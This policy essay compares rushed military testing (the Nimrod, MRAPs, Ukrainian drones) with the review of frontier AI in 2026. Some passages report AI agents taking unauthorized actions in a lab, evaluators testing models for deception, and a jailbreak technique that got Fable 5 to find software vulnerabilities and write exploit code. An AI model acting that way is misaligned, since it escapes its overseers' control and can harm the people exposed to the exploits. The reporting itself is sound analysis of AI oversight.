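The Nimrod gained the ability to refuel in flight because of the Falklands War. In 1982 it needed much more range to patrol the South Atlantic, and a paper on the subject went to the Chiefs of Staff, according to a catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Nimrod Air-to-Air Refuelling Capability*. Engineers fitted the equipment within weeks. The equipment stayed on the aircraft after the war, and the Ministry of Defence made it a permanent modification in 1989.

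Haddon-Cave counted the 1989 modification as one of three design flaws behind the accident. The other two were the position of the duct, which dated from the 1960s, and a cooling system added in the 1970s that kept the duct hot for longer. Both were peacetime decisions, so the rush of 1982 explains only part of what went wrong. It is more telling that in the seven calm years before 1989, engineers failed to ask where overflowing fuel would go.

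They had another opportunity between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the ministry drew up a safety case, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and show that it was under control. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

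This assumption probably explains why people so rarely carry out deferred tests. Each uneventful year makes the test look less necessary, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an aircraft has refuelled n times without a fire, the upper limit on the risk per refuelling, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/n. After 1,000 safe refuellings, the risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which no airworthiness official would knowingly accept.

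Chapter 13 of the review, which the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA has put online, examines how financial pressure and repeated reorganization after 1998 also affected the ministry's management of airworthiness. The government strengthened safety review in 2010 by setting up the Military Aviation Authority, a separate regulator inside the ministry, but this was 28 years after the original modification.

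### Armoured trucks for Iraq

Equipment bought in a hurry can also be tested seriously. By 2006 roadside bombs were causing most American deaths in Iraq. The Humvee, the Army's standard light vehicle, protected troops poorly because its flat underside took the full force of a blast. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) sit higher and have V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts. Marines in western Iraq asked for more than a thousand MRAPs in February 2005, but the request stalled for well over a year. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's highest priority.

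The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before testing had finished, as the Army had with the B-29. To reduce the risk, it chose designs based on technology that other armies, notably South Africa's, had used for decades, and it bought from several companies at once so that one bad design could not end the programme. Meanwhile, testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland set off explosives under sample vehicles, and some candidates dropped out after the results. Tests continued after the first vehicles reached Iraq, and manufacturers changed later batches in response.

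The vehicles were tall and heavy and rolled over easily, which killed some soldiers. They also handled poorly on Afghanistan's rough tracks, so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter version.

Gates credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disagreed. Using casualty records from Army units, they found that replacing unarmoured vehicles with moderately armoured ones saved lives, but that MRAPs, at about three times the price of the moderately armoured vehicles, did not reduce deaths measurably further. The comparison is difficult because commanders tended to send the best-protected vehicles to the most dangerous roads. The blast tests could not have settled this dispute over value for money, but the purchase still counts as a success for testing because they examined the danger that troops needed the vehicle for.

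### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The M16 rifle had jammed in combat in Vietnam, and a new anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, was doing badly in tests. A letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recalls that the Senate voted for the new office by 91 to 5. The services still run their own trials. The director's staff approve the plans, watch the tests and report both to the defense secretary and to Congress. Operational testing asks whether a weapon will be useful in combat, beyond whether it meets its technical specifications, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a campaigning group that opposes the recent cuts.)

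On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He argued in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that redundant and non-statutory work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official gave DefenseScoop a lower figure of 82 civilians, but on either count the office lost well over half of its civilian staff.

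GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on a support contract. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The Army's new rifle was among those dropped, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, although the failures of an earlier rifle had helped lead to the office's creation.

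The staff also told GAO they were worried that the services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Congress created this fast route in 2015, and it does not require an emergency. The law does not explicitly put middle-tier programmes under the test office, which was overseeing only 15 of about 110 in February 2026.

Hegseth has defended this trade-off. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that people also die when a weapon arrives too late. The history of the MRAP request partly supports this argument. Military Times notes that GAO found a higher risk of missed defects but no confirmed case of one. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because a smaller test office is less likely to discover one and hidden defects can take years to appear.

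Outsiders have also lost access to the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which Representative Donald Norcross also signed. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the two were demanding an explanation. Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts, but they reasonably point out in the letter that the reports were never secret.

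Hegseth made the staff cuts in May 2025, nine months before the war with Iran began, so the war cannot have caused them. But they show how much of a review can disappear without any change in the law. Hegseth's order cut whatever Congress had not specifically required. The Barrier Removal Board, which his department later created to speed up military AI, can likewise waive requirements that are not in statute.

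### Drone approval in Ukraine

Ukraine, fighting for its survival, has cut testing time more sharply than any of these programmes. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a new weapon typically took one to two years to pass its trials and enter service, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, by a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. By December 2022, a simpler procedure had approved seven drones in 30 days, according to the defence minister, as reported in Egypt Independent's *Ukraine's army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*.

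In October 2023 the government went further, dropping a second round of tests and a ministry commission meeting and limiting approval of drones and jamming equipment to ten days. State agencies could buy an item even before approval if it had passed a joint test with the manufacturer or already had a NATO stock number (Petrenko, 2023, *Ukrainian government approves ramping up domestic production of electronic warfare systems*). The defence ministry called the earlier delays unacceptable in wartime (Ukrinform, *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*). CSIS found that in practice approval often takes two weeks for drones and can take up to three months for other equipment.

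On 25 November 2026 Ukraine's government loosened the rules again. Drone makers no longer have to wait for the army to state a need for their model, and jamming equipment that has passed its tests gets approval within ten days, with the manufacturer responsible for the accuracy of the data, according to Ukrinform's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин*. Ukraine has shortened its review but still requires testing.

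Ukraine approved 650 drone systems between January and 22 September 2026, or about 17 a week, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). Output rose from roughly 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

Evidence about quality comes mostly from complaints. In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones, claimed that up to 60% of the attack drones the state had bought were faulty or needed extensive rework, according to NV's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025). He blamed slow deliveries and the General Staff's rigid specifications rather than a lack of testing. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems* reports that Robert Brovdi,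 who commands Ukraine's drone forces, complained that because of poor warheads his troops had used six drones on a building that should have needed two.

Soldiers also described faults in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026) that his unit had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Quality varied from batch to batch, partly because many makers wind the delicate fibre on homemade machines, and a momentary power cut can ruin a batch.

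A longer approval process would not have caught most of these faults. Approval applies to a whole model but is based on a few samples, and good samples reveal little about the quality of a batch that was wound during a blackout. Production checks matter more, but they have weakened too. CSIS found that military representatives, who oversaw production at state contractors before 2022, do not usually oversee private manufacturers.

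Users do some of the checking instead. Many units can choose their own drones, so a maker with a bad reputation may lose orders. According to Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP (2026), a defence ministry order of March 2026 also requires the ministry to base its drone purchases on battlefield data and proven effectiveness. This works tolerably well for a cheap drone that flies once, because failures show up quickly and usually only the drone is lost. It would have been a terrible way to test the Nimrod, which carried 14 people and had a fault that went undetected for decades.

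Wartime approvals in Ukraine expire when the war ends, and officials told CSIS they expect every system to go through the full process after that. The ministry approved 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026. If each needs a year or more of trials, as before 2022, officials will be under strong pressure to accept a good combat record instead of tests.

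## Which reviews of frontier AI exist, and which could a government switch off?

Most reviews of frontier AI have no basis in statute, and even a statute did not protect the Pentagon's test office from deep cuts. No U.S. federal law requires outside testing of a model before release, so a developer can stop most of that testing by declining to take part. California and the European Union have binding laws, but their exemptions cover much of what a government at war would want to do with a model.

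### Tests by developers and the evaluators they hire

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer's staff measure how much it could help with dangerous work such as hacking or making biological weapons. They also "red-team" it, attacking its safeguards as a hostile user would. Some developers also write a safety case, the kind of document that missed the Nimrod's main dangers. Developers write the policies governing these reviews and can change them.

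A government at war would have little reason to abolish these tests, because an army needs to know whether a model works, much as DuPont needed the Hanford reactors to run. But the government might want the model sooner, and the developer could then shorten the tests, particularly those for dangers the army would not notice when using the model.

Developers also ask private organizations to test some models. METR, for example, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their users. The developer decides what these evaluators may see and for how long. Nobody has settled how much access is enough, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

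A developer can end this kind of review by letting an agreement lapse, and a government could end it by restricting a model to its own citizens or to people with security clearances. RUSI observes that some evaluators have moved closer to national security agencies to develop their methods. Those evaluators might keep their access in a war, but it would then depend on agencies that want to use the model.

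### The American and British institutes

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

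CAISI can neither require developers to submit models nor block releases. Developers can withdraw whenever they like, which Sexton (2026) criticizes in *Check Before Launch* while arguing for compulsory vetting. The government could also end the arrangement easily. CAISI's leaders serve at the pleasure of the commerce secretary, who could reassign them or leave their posts unfilled.

In a war, though, officials would probably want to keep CAISI's testing but stop sharing the results. The evaluations show the government what the newest models can do, including how they could be used in an attack, and an executive order of June 2026 already provides for classified benchmarks.

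The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on developers' cooperation. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. The preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. In August the institute's testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the laboratory.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

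One withheld model is weak evidence of a trend, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. But the episode shows how easily a voluntary review can be ended, because the institute had no legal right to the model. And since Britain spends much more on this work than the United States, allowing only American testers would probably remove more testing capacity than it kept.

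### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

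Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

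The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

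The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that missed a deadline would face no legal penalty, but it might worry about losing the administration's goodwill.

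The outside auditors are the most useful addition, because Meta and Nvidia are not among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements. But each company chooses its own auditor, who assesses the company's controls and does not decide whether a model is safe to release.

The officials who oversee the accord also have other priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering. In October the task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But in a war, Michael's department would be pressing for the newest models while he helped supervise the checks on them. The arrangement resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's, but the task force has no statutory duty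 to protect the public, and it could simply let a deadline pass.

### State and European law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a capable model that needed less computing. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

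SB 53 does not require outside testing, so it mainly protects publication. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but allows only 72 hours to report incidents.

The federal government could limit the reach of California's SB 53 in several ways. The law centers on "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon lawfully used a model to choose targets, SB 53 would not require the developer to assess the danger, even if more than 50 people could die.

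Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that barred a company from disclosing test results would presumably create such a conflict, while one that only required quick delivery would not. The federal government could therefore switch off part of SB 53 for a particular model without going to Congress. Developers may also redact their published reports to protect national security, but they must keep the full versions for five years, which would at least help a later inquiry.

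The state laws would still apply to commercial models unless Congress overrode them or a court struck them down. The White House has asked Congress to override them, in a proposal summarized in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but Congress had not enacted it by July 2026.

Congress might also remove state law by accident while trying to strengthen review. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would replace the state laws and make CAISI's evaluations compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had the methods and staff to replace them. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, developers could release a model without a finished review, which the FDA's deadlines do not allow.

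The EU AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information under Article 91, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American order of June 2026, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government previews. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

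Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. If a company sells the same system to an army and to the public, the Act still covers the civilian version but not a version made only for the army. So European regulators would have little authority over a model that a developer had adapted for secret military work.

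High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or critical infrastructure, normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority allow one into use before that assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system and apply for permission afterwards, but if the national authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

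This is a better arrangement for postponed review than those for the Nimrod or the Pentagon's urgent purchases, because someone has a continuing duty to finish the check. But it would matter little for frontier models, because the AI Office evaluates them under a different part of the Act.

The American government could stop a company from supplying a model to Europe, although it cannot repeal a European law. The AI Office would still have the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but it would have no practical way to examine that one.

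### Powers over a developer

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of it. The Act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' when the national defence requires it. An order with an early delivery date could leave little time for safety tests, though the Act does not cancel them. The Act also shields companies from liability for harm that results from obeying an order, much as the government's promises to pay for accidents protect companies that do hazardous work.

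A company may refuse a priority order under the Defense Production Act for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product from the one it sells, though a court might disagree. In February 2026 Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which wanted limits on the military use of its models. In March the Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply chain risk.

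The Act can also strengthen review. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden had imposed the requirement without Congress, so Trump could easily remove it without Congress too.

Export controls are a more direct threat to outside evaluators, many of whom are foreign. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with foreigners, even inside the United States. It is unclear whether this covers someone abroad who only uses a model on an American server. The software never leaves the country in such cases, according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites.

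Under the executive order on classification, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. They could classify CAISI's findings immediately, but to classify a company's own test results they would need a contract that gave the government control of the results, or a special power such as those over nuclear weapons information and patent applications. Government evaluators may therefore be easier to silence than private ones, at least until the private ones accept government contracts.

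### The shutdown of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses.

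Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

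On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Only some outside testers kept access to the model. CAISI could still test it, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that both were extremely strong. Amazon also helped review the evidence. The directive's wording covered foreign staff at the UK institute and at private evaluators, but Anthropic has not said publicly whether any of them received an exception. Developers evaluating Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service lost access, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The public could not test the model either, and a new scheme for reporting jailbreaks could not start until the model returned.

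Officials were responding to a reported flaw in a model's safeguards, and stopping access during an investigation can be sensible, so this was not simply a case of a government suppressing safety review. But Sexton notes that the directive did not follow a systematic evaluation, and that Amazon had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing. Anthropic says it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government never published a technical case against it.

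The main problem for safety review was that the directive restricted access by nationality, regardless of why someone wanted the model. It applied to a British safety tester as it did to any other foreign user, and even to foreign researchers inside Anthropic. A wartime order meant to keep a model from an enemy could cut off outside review in the same way, even if no official intended it.

The courts offered little immediate protection. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, when the models had been offline for 11 days, arguing that no statute authorized the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would provide a clearer procedure for suspending models. Licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model,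 even during development.

The episode also shifted testing toward the American government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised selected government partners greater access to important new models and their safeguards before release. Two months later it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. No public evidence shows that the directive caused that decision, but losing its two best models for 18 days gave Anthropic a reason to be careful about foreign access.

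### Which reviews would be easiest to end?

The table ranks the reviews by how easy they would be to end for a commercial model, easiest first. The ranking depends mainly on how many people would have to agree and whether anyone could challenge their decision.

| Review | Who performs it | Authority | What would stop it | How easily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits under the White House accord | Auditors hired by the six companies | Voluntary pledge | A company's withdrawal, or officials ignoring the deadlines | Very easily |
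| British tests before release | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | A company's refusal, or a US export order | Very easily, as with Mythos 5.1 |
| Private outside tests | Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research | Agreement with the developer | The developer's decision, or an order restricting access by nationality or clearance | Very easily |
| US government tests | CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five developers | A company's withdrawal, or a decision by the commerce secretary | Easily, though officials would more likely make the results secret |
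| Developers' own tests | Company staff | Company policy, which California requires large developers to publish and follow | A company's decision, or pressure from an urgent government order | Easy to shorten, hard to end |
| State reporting rules | Developers, who report to the state and the public | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | A conflicting federal contract (in California), an act of Congress or a court ruling | Hard for commercial uses, but California already exempts risks from lawful federal activity |
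| European evaluations | EU AI Office and experts it appoints | EU AI Act | A new EU law, or a US order that stops supply to Europe | Hard to repeal, but Washington could cut off access to a model |

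## How much of AI evaluation had become secret by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 the US government had classified its main test of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. It had also stopped publishing reports on what models can do and was withholding the rules for its own reviews. Testing continued, but review had moved inside the government. Outsiders know about these changes mainly from one executive order and from people in government and industry who spoke to reporters anonymously.

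### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models. The most important of these agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

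The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

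They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and it can help choose those partners. A developer that allowed only a week would still comply with the order. An earlier draft reportedly set a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

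The order adds that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but that clause limits only this part of the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

The order's review covers a narrow subject. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from attack. A hacking benchmark can measure whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. The Research Service also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

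### The end of public capability reports

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause would last while agencies put the order into effect, and CAISI would keep testing models internally.

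Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, and some officials complained that it assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but pointed out that CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. By his account, the halt put the United States at some disadvantage in its competition with China, as well as reducing openness.

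The pause lasted at least five months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, states as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. In October, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

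Critics of the new arrangement feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both groups could be right, but without published reports, nobody outside could compare the findings before and after the change.

CAISI could not block a release, so publishing its findings was one of its few ways to pressure a developer. After the halt, the public learned CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic rather than from CAISI.

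### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, and many people expected to read it. The official told reporters that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that three unnamed sources then said the government had no plans to publish it.

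Officials went through the document with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it, and allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. This uncertainty matters to Britain, whose institute had tested many American models before release.

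People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, which users cannot download, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and officials from various agencies would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

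The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a strange gap in a system for preventing misuse, because a developer can withdraw a model after release only if it is closed. The full text may give a stronger reason for the exemption.

If these descriptions are accurate, much of the framework would be of little use to an attacker, because vague definitions don't reveal how to break into anything. Such definitions leave officials free to decide which models to review, and outsiders would have noticed that immediately if the government had published the text.

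### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued several federal agencies (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 3 September 2026).

The government responded quickly, releasing 132 pages by 15 September. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page redacted with grey boxes. The first page showed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the correspondence. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria invite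 corruption and lead to mistakes that openness could have prevented.

Later that month the two sides reached an agreement. In a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, who had reportedly helped stop CAISI's reports, runs that office.

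The law gives agencies several grounds for withholding unclassified records. One protects officials' internal deliberations, but it does not normally cover a policy they have adopted. A judge can also read disputed records in private before ruling, which did not happen in the Reynolds case. The suit could still make part of the framework public. The classified benchmark is much harder to obtain through a lawsuit, since courts usually defer to the government on whether disclosure would harm national security.

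### The pause on code-breaking research

In December reporters revealed a second set of restrictions, on research inside the companies. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product takes too long to be practical. A shortcut for solving one of these problems would weaken every system that relies on it. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different problems, which cryptographers chose to withstand quantum computers.

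VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that during the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He writes that the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

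Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report of the same day, cites two unnamed people as saying that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. Google's research nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, let the agency see significant findings first and limit what commercial users could do. It had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

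On 2 December the NSA warned publicly that some encryption was weaker than believed, and urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, they will not publish their methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

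On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies to defend themselves against foreign spies. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carries the statement and reports that the agency did not immediately answer further questions. The reply does not settle whether the NSA made the request, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. Reuters and Axios separately reached similar accounts.

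VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. His claim about rejected models has much weaker support than the one about encryption. He names no models, gives no reasons for the rejections and attributes them to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. The two models withdrawn in June may be among these models. If officials have rejected others, the review is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an objection as a refusal.

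The pause resembles the silence that Szilard sought from physicists in 1939, except that this time the state requested it. It may also have affected safety review directly. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. If the pause covers such tests, the developers will know less about their next models, though the loss is much smaller if it covers only attempts to extend the findings.

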